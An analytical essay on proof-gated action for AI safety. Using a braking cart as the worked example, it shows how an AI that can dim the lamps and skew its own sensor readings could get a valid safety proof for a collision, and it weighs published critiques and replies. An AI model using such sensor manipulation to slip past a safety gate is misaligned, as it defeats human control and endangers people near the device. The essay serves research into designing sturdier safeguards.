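# The argument that a capable AI could defeat proof-gated action by manipulating its own sensor inputs

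## How a proof-gated device decides whether to act

Proof-gated action is a proposed way of keeping powerful AI systems safe. An AI may propose any action, but a physical device, such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser, carries it out only after a checker has accepted a formal proof that the action meets a written safety specification. The checker and its hardware make up the gate, which stands between the AI and the device's motors or brakes. Supporters value this approach because nobody has to trust the AI or understand its inner workings.

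A proof about a physical action must start from a description of the current situation, which the device gets from its sensors. One objection is that an AI able to influence what the sensors measure could make that description false, and so obtain permission for a harmful act with a valid proof. Judging this objection requires distinguishing what the proof establishes from what it assumes.

### Formal proof and who may write it

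A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact logical language. Each line is an axiom, an assumption, or a statement that follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A program can check a proof mechanically by comparing each line with the rule it cites and rejecting the whole proof at the first mismatch. Finding a proof is harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, a 2020 guide for engineers, notes that for many problems, finding a solution of size n takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, while checking it takes only some fixed power of n. If n is 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ and n² is 10,000.

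An example from the Linux operating system shows what a short formal proof looks like. Linux lets users load small programs into its core, the kernel, once a built-in analyser has checked that they never write outside their own memory. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records, one after the other, into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is anywhere from 0 to 800. The second starts at byte u and may fill the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest and the program is safe. The analyser rejects the program because it tracks the range of each quantity separately. It finds that the start and the length could each be as high as 800, which adds up to 1,600.

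An untrusted outside solver then supplies a proof in 33 steps and 852 bytes. The proof shows that the furthest end point equals 800, so assuming that it lies beyond 800 leads to a contradiction. A checker inside the kernel compares every step with a list of 50 rules, and the kernel accepts the program. A machine-checkable proof that accompanies the thing it concerns, as this one does, is called a certificate. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) notes that in practice a certificate can contain just enough hints for a specialised checker to rebuild the full proof efficiently.

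The technique, called proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee applied it to programs that filter network traffic. The kernel validated each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter with no further checks. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula explained why the producer's honesty doesn't matter. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, validation will usually fail. If the altered package passes, its code has still been proven to satisfy the safety policy. The receiver has to trust only the program that validates proofs and the soundness of its own policy.

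An AI can therefore take the place of the untrusted producer. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro built a safety proposal on this point in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They point to a checker for general mathematics that takes up 300 lines of Python. They argue that an AI cannot prove a falsehood, however intelligent it becomes, so a sound checker gives the right verdict regardless of the prover's ability or intentions.

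The checker's soundness matters in practice. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier kernel checker of about five thousand lines, including faulty rules and steps it accepted without examining them, and showed that a forged certificate could get an unsafe program past it. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of its own soundness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of its input. So engineers know how to prevent this kind of failure, at least for small checkers. But Keel still relies on parts its proof does not cover, including the C compiler and the kernel component that writes down the condition to be proved. If that condition is wrong, even a flawless checker is of little use.

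### From programs to physical devices

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from software to machines. They propose provable contracts, which are formal rules governing physical actions. Secure hardware enforces these contracts by checking that an action complies before it happens, and they call such hardware provably compliant. "Meta-contracts" limit who may write or amend the contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate what the scheme could prevent with a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published by the Center for AI Safety, in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. Under provable contracts, neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drone would operate without a proof of safety. If an attacker tried to open the hardware, it would detect the tampering and erase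 its cryptographic keys.

Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* gives the plainest account of the procedure. A participant proposes an action to the contract and attaches a proof that the action meets the contract's requirements. The contract executes the action if and only if the proof passes. Used this way, the contract is a gatekeeper between an AI and the hardware, software or network the AI acts on.

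In the kernel example, the proof concerns only facts inside the computer, such as the size of the buffer, which is 800 bytes because the system allocated that many. A contract for a drone concerns the drone's height and the people underneath it, and the gate can get this information only by measurement. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list "provably valid sensors" among the problems still to solve.

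A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader framework. It defines a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how actions change the environment. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and in the strictest case that guarantee is a formal proof. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would cover the rest of the vehicle, other road users, the road layout and the weather.

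Their definition sets a condition on each component. The specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a proof, a bound on a probability or some comparable assurance. The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should also overapproximate, which means it can be vague about what will happen as long as the range of outcomes it allows always includes the real one. For example, a model that puts a car's stopping distance between 30 and 50 metres is vaguer than one that puts it at 38 metres, but it is a much better basis for a guarantee.

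In the formal version, S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations:

- The AI's policy π chooses an action on the basis of past observations and actions.
- The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
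- The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties, such as those about human behaviour, have no known probabilities. The set of states, S, is separate from the set of observations, O. The policy receives only observations, and the world model specifies how they relate to the state. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's assumptions about the sensors.

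Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the model. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, that lower bound is about 90% after a thousand steps. They add that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those assumptions.

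Proof-gated action is among the strictest designs in this family, because the device acts only when it has a proof. Something close to it already exists for AI agents that work purely in software. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does the computationally demanding work of verifying a safety policy in advance, then checks each action the agent proposes against that policy before the action runs.

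### One command, from sensor to actuator

The device's sensors take readings, and estimation software turns them into a state estimate, x̂, with an error bound, e. The AI proposes an action, a, and writes a certificate for it. The checker then checks each line of the certificate. If every line holds, the gate passes the command to the actuator, the part that moves. If any line fails, the device falls back on a default that must itself be safe. Switching off is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should disable a moving car's controller without a backup that can bring the car to a safe state.

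The gate must also compose the theorem itself, as the kernel does in the Linux case. If the AI could choose which statement to prove, it could prove something true and irrelevant. So the gate fills in x̂, e and a, and the AI's only task is to prove the result:

*For every state x within e of x̂, action a keeps the system in the safe set.*

In symbols, with K for the safe set:

∀x ( |x − x̂| ≤ e → the system, starting from x under action a, stays in K )

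No sensor is exact, so the gate has only a range of states that should contain the true one. The certificate has to cover every state in that range, including the worst, so the AI gains nothing by picking a convenient one.

The steps differ in how much proof supports them:

| Step | What happens | Proved or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Sensors respond to the surroundings | Assumed: the readings reflect the true state |
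| Estimation | Software computes x̂ and e | The arithmetic can have a proof; that the true state lies within e of x̂ is an assumption |
| Proposal | The AI names an action | Needs no trust |
| Certificate | The AI writes a proof of the conditional | Needs no trust, because the checker tests it |
| Check | The gate examines every line | Proved, if the checker is itself verified; the integrity of its hardware is an assumption |
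| Actuation | The device carries out the action | Assumed: motors and brakes perform as the world model describes |

The check proves that *if* the true state lies within e of the estimate, *then* the action is safe. Concluding that the action is safe requires a second premise, the sensing premise, which is that the true state does lie within e of the estimate when the action takes effect. Logic cannot supply this premise, because it is a claim about one place at one moment, and the certificate is valid whether or not the premise is true. Logic also cannot establish that the world model is accurate. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) says that formal verification gives undeniable guarantees about everything a model can do but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

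### A cart and an obstacle

For example, an AI drives a cart in a straight line at 2 m/s toward a fixed obstacle. The brakes slow the cart by 2 m/s every second. At each decision, the AI proposes to continue at the same speed and attaches a certificate. If the gate rejects the certificate, or none arrives in time, the cart brakes. Up to 0.1 s can pass between a distance reading and the brakes taking hold, including the time for sensing, checking and the brake mechanism. A check that takes a few milliseconds, as in Necula and Lee's experiments, fits easily within that limit.

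The cart needs 1.2 m to stop. Braking from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/2b, which here is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m, and the cart covers another vT = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m during the reaction time T.

Mitsch and colleagues proved a more general version of this rule with the theorem prover KeYmaera, for robots that steer along curves and may accelerate at a rate of up to A. Their robot must keep a distance greater than

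v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

from a stationary obstacle. With A at zero the formula shrinks to v²/2b + vT, the cart's 1.2 m. They require strictly more than this distance, so that the robot never touches anything. The cart's specification is a shade more lenient and counts it as safe to come to rest exactly at the obstacle.

The cart measures its distance with a sensor that its designers trust to within 0.3 m, so the gate adds that margin and lets the cart continue only if the reading is at least 1.5 m. Mitsch and colleagues treat measurement error in the same way. In one of their theorems, the robot's measured position is accurate only to within a fixed bound, and the proof still holds once the safety distance accounts for that bound.

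For a reading r of 1.5 m or more, the certificate amounts to four lines:

1. Let x be any distance within 0.3 m of r. Then x is at least r − 0.3.
2. Since r is at least 1.5, x is at least 1.2.
3. Before the brakes can take hold the cart covers at most 0.2 m, which leaves at least 1.0 m.
4. Braking from 2 m/s uses up 1.0 m, so the cart comes to rest at or before the obstacle.

The argument holds for every x in the range because it doesn't assume which one is the true distance. This proves the conditional that the gate requires. If the sensor's reading is off by no more than 0.3 m, the true distance is one of the values the proof covers, so the cart can stop in time.

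The margin cannot be any smaller. If the gate accepted a reading of 1.4 m, the true distance could be 1.1 m, which is within the error bound, and the cart would still be moving at about 0.6 m/s when it reached the obstacle. The statement "for every x within 0.3 m of 1.4, continuing is safe" is therefore false. No AI can produce a valid proof of it, so the gate refuses the command without having to detect bad intentions.

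Each permission covers only a moment, so the rule must also hold when permissions follow one another. After an accepted reading, either the gate accepts a newer one within 0.1 s, and the same four lines apply from the new position, or it does not, and the brakes start slowing the cart with at least 1.0 m to go. From then on, the cart always has enough room to stop. After t seconds of braking its speed is 2 − 2t, so it still needs (2 − 2t)²/4 = (1 − t)² metres to stop. It has covered 2t − t² metres, which leaves at least 1 − 2t + t², and that is also (1 − t)². The cart therefore stops after one second, within the room it had. Mitsch and colleagues base their proof for stationary obstacles on the same fact, that the distance to the obstacle always exceeds the distance the robot needs to brake.

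Suppose the cart starts 3 m from an obstacle, with a reading every 0.1 s and brakes that respond at once. With a perfect sensor, the last reading that passes is 1.6 m. The cart brakes at the next reading, 1.4 m, and stops 0.4 m short of the obstacle. If the sensor always reads 0.3 m too low, the cart brakes earlier, at a true distance of 1.6 m, and stops 0.6 m short. The worst case the designers allowed for is a sensor that always reads 0.3 m too high. It shows 1.5 m when the true distance is 1.2 m, so the gate lets the cart continue. The cart then brakes at 1.0 m and stops right at the obstacle. If the error varies between those extremes from one reading to the next, the cart stops between 0 and 0.6 m away.

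## The argument, premise by premise

In every run of the cart so far, the sensor's error stayed within 0.3 m. Suppose the AI also controls the lamps in the room, and in dim light the sensor reads 0.6 m too far. The specification forbids only collisions, and dimming a lamp does not move the cart, so the gate allows it. The AI dims the lamps and drives on. When the obstacle is 0.9 m away, the sensor shows 1.5 m. The AI submits the usual four-line certificate, every line holds, and the cart continues. The next reading is too low to pass and the cart brakes, but by then it has 0.7 m left and needs 1.0 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s.

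The certificate proved that the cart can stop from any distance between 1.2 m and 1.8 m. The crash did not disprove this, because the cart was outside that range.

The general argument has four premises. In its strongest form, it does not require the AI to forge a proof or to break or bypass the gate.

1. A certificate guarantees that an action is safe only if the sensing premise holds, so that the true state is one of those the certificate covers.
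2. The gate cannot prove the sensing premise, because all its information about the physical state comes from the readings whose accuracy is in question.
3. The AI can affect those readings, or their relation to the true state, through actions that the gate allows or through other influence it has.
4. The AI searches for plans that pass the gate and serve an end the specification was meant to block, and it is capable enough to find plans that work through the influence described in premise 3.

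Therefore the AI can obtain a valid certificate for an unsafe action.

The "other influence" in premise 3 is anything that does not pass through the gate, such as a network connection, a second machine or a request to a staff member.

### How the conclusion follows

Premise 1 restates the form of the theorem that the gate poses, and other current designs share that form. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that gives a solver one formula combining the current state, the proposed action and a set of safety axioms. A positive result shows that the action is consistent with the axioms in the recorded state, which may differ from the actual state. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) describes a conservative rule for robots that authorises an action only if it meets every constraint throughout an uncertainty set around the estimated state. The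 calculation does not ensure that the set contains the true state.

Premise 2 holds because different situations can produce the same reading. A reading of 1.5 m may come from an obstacle 1.5 m away in bright light or 0.9 m away in dim light, and a gate that has only the reading must treat both cases alike. More sensors make a false picture harder to arrange, but they too supply only readings. Sensor readings are a form of evidence, so Tegmark and Omohundro's reason for wanting proofs applies to them as well. They argue that an adversary can easily manufacture or manipulate evidence, so only mathematical proof deserves absolute trust.

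Suppose all four premises hold. The AI finds a plan that moves the estimate away from the true state by more than the error bound and ends in an action that is safe from every state near the estimate but unsafe from the true one. The theorem that the gate requires is therefore true, so the AI can prove it and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The proof doesn't cover the true state, and the gate has no other proof that would reveal the gap, so the device carries out the action.

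This reasoning works only if "affect" in premise 3 has a fairly strong meaning. Nearly everything the AI does affects some reading, and driving the cart forward is supposed to change the measured distance. The conclusion requires that the AI can reach at least one situation in which the readings would pass and the action would be unsafe. Each gated step toward that situation also needs its own valid certificate. If dim light made the sensor read only 0.2 m too far, the AI would have affected the reading but gained nothing, because the gate already allows for 0.3 m. So premise 3 has to mean that the AI can make a reading wrong by more than the margin, and whether it can depends on the device.

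### The same problem in program synthesis

Computer scientists met this problem in reactive synthesis, where a program builds a controller from a specification. The specification usually has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system fulfils these guarantees." Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach's promise to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

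Their technical example involves requests and grants. The specification assumes that the environment keeps sending requests forever but never repeats a request until the system has granted it. In return, the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment can only send another too early or stay silent. Either choice violates an assumption, so the system no longer has to grant anything. The standard method treats this as a success because it counts a failure only when the environment meets the assumptions and the system breaks its guarantees.

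In both synthesis and proof-gated action, a statement of the form "if A, then B" places no limit on a system that can make A false, but breaking A has a different effect in each. In synthesis, it is an easy way to make the whole statement true. The gate's theorem covers every state in the range and must already be true for the AI to prove it, so breaking the sensing premise instead makes the theorem irrelevant to what actually happens.

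The example also bears on premise 4, because a synthesis program has no motives. It searches for any controller that meets the specification, and may find one that undermines its own assumptions. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a tool that looks for positions from which a system can win by forcing its environment to break the assumptions. In one case, a secondary robot could not avoid getting stuck, which violated an assumption.

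Bloem and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, under which a system must never prevent the environment from fulfilling the assumptions. One way to ensure this is to use only assumptions that the environment can fulfil whatever the system does, although they consider that condition rather strong. For a proof-gated device, the condition would mean that the sensing premise holds whatever the AI does, which contradicts premise 3.

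### Removing one premise at a time

Premise 1 fails for any action that is safe in every possible state. If the cart's motor were too weak to make a collision damaging, the gate could let it continue without using the distance, and the AI would gain nothing from a false reading. But many useful actions, such as flying a drone over a street, are safe in some situations and dangerous in others.

Premise 2 fails when the gate can establish a fact without measuring it, as the Linux kernel can with the size of its own buffer. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extend this idea to some facts outside the computer. Their system lets an AI agent make payments or bookings only with a proof that each step complies with a contract. The gate records each payment's spending limit in its own ledger before asking the payment provider to issue the payment. If only the gate can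 have payments issued and the provider enforces the limits, charges can't exceed the ledger's total, so the gate has an upper bound on spending without observing it. By contrast, the gate doesn't set the distance between a cart and an obstacle, so it has to measure that distance.

If premise 3 fails, the AI cannot make the readings wrong. It could still wait for a moment when the sensor happens to be wrong, but it would need some independent way to recognise that moment, and the sensor's own faults would limit how often such moments occurred. Ciliberto and colleagues cut off the AI's influence by running the agent in isolation, so that it can act only through requests the gate has accepted. They prove that, under their other assumptions, the safety guarantee then holds for every agent, including a hostile one. They also consider an agent that is not isolated. If it can make the world unsafe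 while the gate's record stays the same, the record becomes false, and adding more possibilities to the gate's model of its tools cannot fix that.

But isolation blocks only influence that bypasses the gate, and the AI in the lamp example had permission to dim the lamps. Ciliberto and colleagues separately assume that every permitted operation, whatever its input, leaves the gate's record a true description of the world. Somebody has to establish this for each operation. For the cart, that would mean showing that nothing the AI is permitted to do can push the sensor's error beyond 0.3 m.

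Without premise 4, false estimates still occur, but only by accident. In Or's main example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.25 s to react and brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a margin of 0.2 m, it needs 0.95 m of clear space. A hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 m of clearance that the robot can rely on, so it should not proceed. But if the robot's map is out of date, the aisle looks clear, and a gate that accepts the map without checking it authorises the move. Or calls this a silent failure, because the system keeps running with high confidence while it acts on false information. Engineers can use experience with the sensors to estimate how often such accidents happen, but that experience is a poor guide once an AI is searching for the conditions that produce them.

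Tegmark and Omohundro offer a general reason to take the capability in premise 4 seriously. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. The sensing premise is such a property. But the theorem shows only that the property fails in some situation compatible with the axioms, which may never arise and which the AI may have no means of creating. So the theorem supports premise 4 only where premise 3 already holds.

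### Four other ways a gate can fail

To help tell sensor manipulation from other failures, we can ask whether the gate would still accept the action given the true state instead of the estimate. In the lamp example, the gate would refuse. The cart cannot stop in time from 0.9 m, so the statement that it can is false and has no proof.

A bug in the checker fails this test. A faulty checker may accept a forged certificate even when the gate's information about the world is perfect. The checker that Cai and colleagues examined, for example, accepted an unsafe program. Engineers can repair such a bug, and a second, independently written checker would probably reject the forgery, but it would still accept the certificate from the lamp example, because that proof contains no error.

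If the specification is badly written, knowing the true state doesn't prevent harm either, because the rules allow it. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. Every booking could comply and the trip would still be unusable. The contract lacks what they call "adequacy", the condition that a world described by a compliant record is in fact safe. Sensor manipulation instead destroys "fidelity", their term for the condition that the gate's record truly describes the world.

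A specification that forbade dimming the lamps would have blocked this plan, so the lamp example could also be read as a specification error. But a specification that relies on such clauses needs one for every way the AI could disturb the sensor, including ways nobody has thought of.

An inaccurate model of dynamics misdescribes how the device or its surroundings behave. Suppose the cart's brakes have worn down and slow it by only 1 m/s every second, so it needs 2.2 m to stop. Even if the gate has the exact distance to the obstacle, 1.5 m, it lets the cart continue, and the cart hits the obstacle at about 1.2 m/s. Measuring the brakes again would correct the model. Dalrymple and colleagues include the sensors in their world model, so in their framework a false sensing premise is a modelling error too. But they acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough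 for safety, because whether an action is safe also depends on starting conditions, which have to come from observation.

The most similar case is an outside attacker who spoofs the sensors. There too, a gate with access to the true state would refuse the action. But an outsider has to reach the sensor, its wiring or its surroundings against the operator's wishes, so locks, seals and cryptographic signatures are useful defences. The AI already has permission to act, decides when to submit a proposal, and knows which readings would pass because it writes the certificates. It also doesn't need to touch the sensor. In the lamp example, the sensor and its cable are intact, and a signature on the reading of 1.5 m would be genuine. As Ciliberto and colleagues put it, authentication establishes where a report came from, "not that the report is true."

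### Proving the sensors correct too

A defender of proof-gated action may reply that the sensors belong in the world model. If designers know that dim light adds 0.6 m to the reading, they can put this in the model, and the certificate must then account for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers may want to hold sensors to the strictest level on the paper's scale, which requires a specification to hold in all possible worlds. They also endorse Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to build large systems from simple parts, including sensors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering.

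Proving that a sensor works correctly would remove some errors, but such a proof concerns only how the sensor responds to what reaches it. For example, a camera facing a mirror and a camera facing an open corridor may receive the same light. Both can work perfectly and produce the same image. Because both scenes are possible, no proof about the camera alone can show that the corridor is open, even if the proof holds in every possible world. Showing that requires an assumption about the camera's surroundings, namely that there is no mirror.

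Proving that assumption requires further observations, which rest on assumptions of their own. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes this complaint about world models in general in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that they move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

Whether this regress matters depends on where it stops. The cart's designers could bring the lamps into the model in two ways. They could require a reading of 1.5 m in bright light and 1.8 m in dim light, but the gate would then need a light meter, and the argument about the distance sensor would apply to the meter too. Alternatively, they could assume an error of up to 0.6 m at all times and require a reading of 1.8 m whatever the lighting. This avoids the light meter but assumes that no setting of the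 lamps produces an error above 0.6 m. If that assumption is correct, the AI gains nothing by dimming the lamps. The drawback is that when the sensor is accurate, the cart stops at least 0.6 m short of the obstacle.

So the regress can end harmlessly in an unproved assumption, provided that the assumption stays true whatever the AI does with the influence it has. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises another assumption that is hard to avoid, which is that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wires and transistors. A buyer has no straightforward way to confirm this. A manufacturing defect could make the assumption false, but an AI cannot make it false if it had no part in making or maintaining the machine and cannot alter it.

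The margin must also leave the device useful, which may not be possible. Ciliberto and colleagues consider a model broad enough to cover every change that any agent could cause. If those changes include a violation of the contract during every operation, the gate can never authorise anything. Similarly, if something under the AI's control could make the cart's sensor show any distance, no reading would be high enough and the cart would never move.

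In practice, people have to decide where to stop. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend drawing up a tree of assumptions, in which each branch ends in something that has been proved, that a named party commits to maintaining, that testing or monitoring makes less likely to fail, or that everyone accepts as a risk. The tree makes it much easier to see what a guarantee depends on. But they point out that a promise to take responsibility for a failure is no substitute for evidence that the failure won't happen. Test results also need careful interpretation, because a sensor that performed well in a thousand ordinary rooms may not do so in a room that an AI has arranged.

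### A strong and a weak conclusion

People can draw a weak or a strong conclusion from this argument. The weak conclusion is that a physical guarantee is only as reliable as its sensing premise. This conclusion requires only premises 1 and 2, so it applies even when the AI is honest. If engineers are 99% confident that the sensing premise holds for an action, even a flawless certificate justifies only 99% confidence that the action is safe. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have little reason to dispute this, since their definition makes every guarantee relative to a world model. Premises 3 and 4 also imply that engineers cannot take the 99% figure from the sensor's ordinary record if the AI helps to determine the conditions in which the sensor works.

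The premises don't support the strong conclusion that no proof-gated device can offer any guarantee about the physical world. Premises 3 and 4 describe a particular AI with particular influence over a particular device, so they show at most that some AIs can defeat some gates. The strong conclusion requires that, for every device worth building, an AI could overcome every margin that leaves the device useful. The cart with the 1.8 m threshold is a counterexample, provided that the AI can disturb the sensor only through the lamps and the assumption about the lamps is correct. Under those conditions, a more capable AI could not defeat the cart either, because greater capability only helps an AI find weaknesses that exist.

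The lamp example is also consistent with Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that no AI can do what is provably impossible. The cart's certificate rules out a collision only from the distances it covers, and the crash began from a distance it doesn't cover.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* comes closer to the strong conclusion. It predicts that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that the best available guarantees will cover only rough approximations over short periods. These predictions are mostly about the near term and rest mainly on the difficulty of modelling and measuring complicated things such as human bodies. That difficulty would remain even if no AI ever tried to mislead a sensor, and it matters much less for a cart approaching a wall than for a machine that must show that a strand of DNA is harmless. The argument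 from manipulation can apply even to the simplest device, but only if the AI can push the state estimate further from the truth than the gate's margin allows.

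## What published critiques say about sensing, and how defenders reply

Since 2024, several researchers have published objections to provably safe AI, some of them about measurement. Most critics attribute bad measurements to the complexity of the world, the limits of instruments, and incomplete knowledge. The manipulation argument adds that an AI could deliberately make the measurements worse, so a reply that addresses the other problems may not answer it.

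### Dickson and the Mars lander

Andrew Dickson published the most detailed critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in August 2024. He starts by arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

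He then turns to initial conditions, the state of the world when a prediction starts. Even a perfect model of biology could not predict what a new virus would do to someone without detailed data about that person's body. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The work took years, produced 1.4 petabytes of data and still needed people to correct errors by hand.

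Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical system would need intensive, continuous inspections, because buyers cannot easily confirm that a machine matches its proof. The problem is worse for an online service, because the user cannot inspect the remote system at all.

These points support premise 2, that the gate cannot prove that its picture of the world is accurate, but they give little support to premise 3. The lander had to rely on its instruments, but nothing on Mars was trying to falsify their readings. Dickson does discuss adversaries. He argues that because people and AIs will search for weaknesses, only guarantees very close to 100% would be worth having, and physical systems cannot have those. But he does not describe an adversary that corrupts the information a proof starts from. The closest he comes is the possibility of a secret backdoor in the machine, which an AI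 using only permitted actions would not need.

### Accuracy without exactness

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, gave the fullest reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect. But she relies on overapproximation, as the original paper did, and argues that a guarantee needs an accurate model but not an exact one. She thinks complete initial conditions matter only for a model that predicts one exact future rather than a range of futures.

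Her biological example shows how much work this can save. Dickson assumed that judging a virus would mean simulating a whole human body for years. Ammann asks only whether any protein in the virus can help it enter a human cell. Scientists would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, she argues, they can rule out infection without knowing much about the rest of the body. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that the wider screening system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities.

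This answers Dickson well, but it is much weaker against the argument from manipulation. The gate on the cart is already inexact in Ammann's sense, since it works with a range of distances. When the AI dims the lamps, the true distance falls outside that range, so the gate's claim is false as well as inexact. A wider range would make the claim true again, but choosing the width requires knowing how far the AI can shift the reading. Ammann doesn't explain where that knowledge would come from.

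She also narrows the claim to say that guaranteed safe AI suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. She does not think it is promising for chatbots. A narrow field has fewer things to model, but the AI does not always have less influence over it. For example, an AI that balances a power grid controls some of the equipment whose behaviour the meters measure.

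Finally, Ammann repeats a point from the original paper, that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world and this one at least makes them explicit. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, defends formal methods in similar terms, arguing that a proof's assumptions are the conditions that give it meaning, not weaknesses.

Writing down the sensing assumption helps engineers question it. If it says the error is at most 0.3 m, they can ask how anyone knows that and whether it holds in the dark. But the AI writes its certificates against the same bound, so it can tell how large an error would break the assumption. A written assumption protects people only if they test it against everything the AI can do, or remove the AI's means of breaking it.

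Ammann suggests matching proofs to machines with cryptographic authentication and tamper-evident hardware. This would show which machine a proof belongs to, but not whether the scene in front of the machine's sensors is misleading.

### From properties to reality

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes four levels and says the gap between each level and the next is a serious difficulty. The first is a property, something that should always or never be true, such as the cart never hitting anything. The second is a specification, which describes what the system does and in the cart's case includes the rule that a reading must be at least 1.5 m. The third is the implementation that does it, which for the cart is the software and the brakes. The fourth is reality, which is what people care about, and here it is a room with a lamp in it.

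The AI that dims the lamps exploits the gap between the implementation and reality. Supporters of formal methods accept that this gap exists. According to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025), a post from within the field, proofs of software correctness give assurance that the implementation matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

Hatfield-Dodds attributes the last gap to reality being complicated and partly unknown. He notes that biologists don't know what all human DNA does, and jokes that proving DNA safe would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would prefer people to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers that worry them and asking why each would or wouldn't arise. A threat model for a proof-gated device ought to include an AI that interferes with what the sensors measure, but he doesn't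 mention this case.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made a stronger claim in a comment that Ammann quotes: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". An open world is one in which things can happen that the designers never considered. Dietterich argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of what the system doesn't know, and that no such measure is possible. The cart's 0.3 m is a small example of an imperfect one. It is supposed to express how wrong the sensor might be, but it is no longer accurate when the lights go down.

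This claim is too strong, because a gate needs only an upper limit on its error, not a perfect account of its uncertainty, and designers can make that limit generous. The cart with the 1.8 m threshold is safe as long as the error never exceeds 0.6 m, even if nobody knows how errors vary below that. But Dietterich is right that proof alone cannot establish such a limit in an open world, because the proof would have to cover causes of error that nobody has thought of.

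Ammann treats this as an objection to safety specifications. She replies that designers can specify which states to avoid without defining everything people value, and that a simpler backup controller can take over when necessary. This makes the specification easier to write but doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because a list of forbidden states is of little use if the gate cannot detect the current state.

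### What the proposals concede

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge part of the problem in *Provably safe systems*, where their tenth research challenge calls for provably valid sensors. They warn that someone might hack a single video camera and alter its stream. They suggest checking several sensors against one another and call for a formal framework for measuring and improving the reliability of sensor data. They eventually want extremely high confidence in the state of a physical system, supported by cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs.

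The previous challenge is to prove that a device would detect every physically possible attack, using sensors for things such as temperature, pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields. The gate's own protection against tampering therefore relies on sensors too, so this challenge also affects that protection.

Hacking the camera is only one form of the problem. The AI could also dim the lamps, and a method that protects only the data would not help then, because the AI would have changed the room itself.

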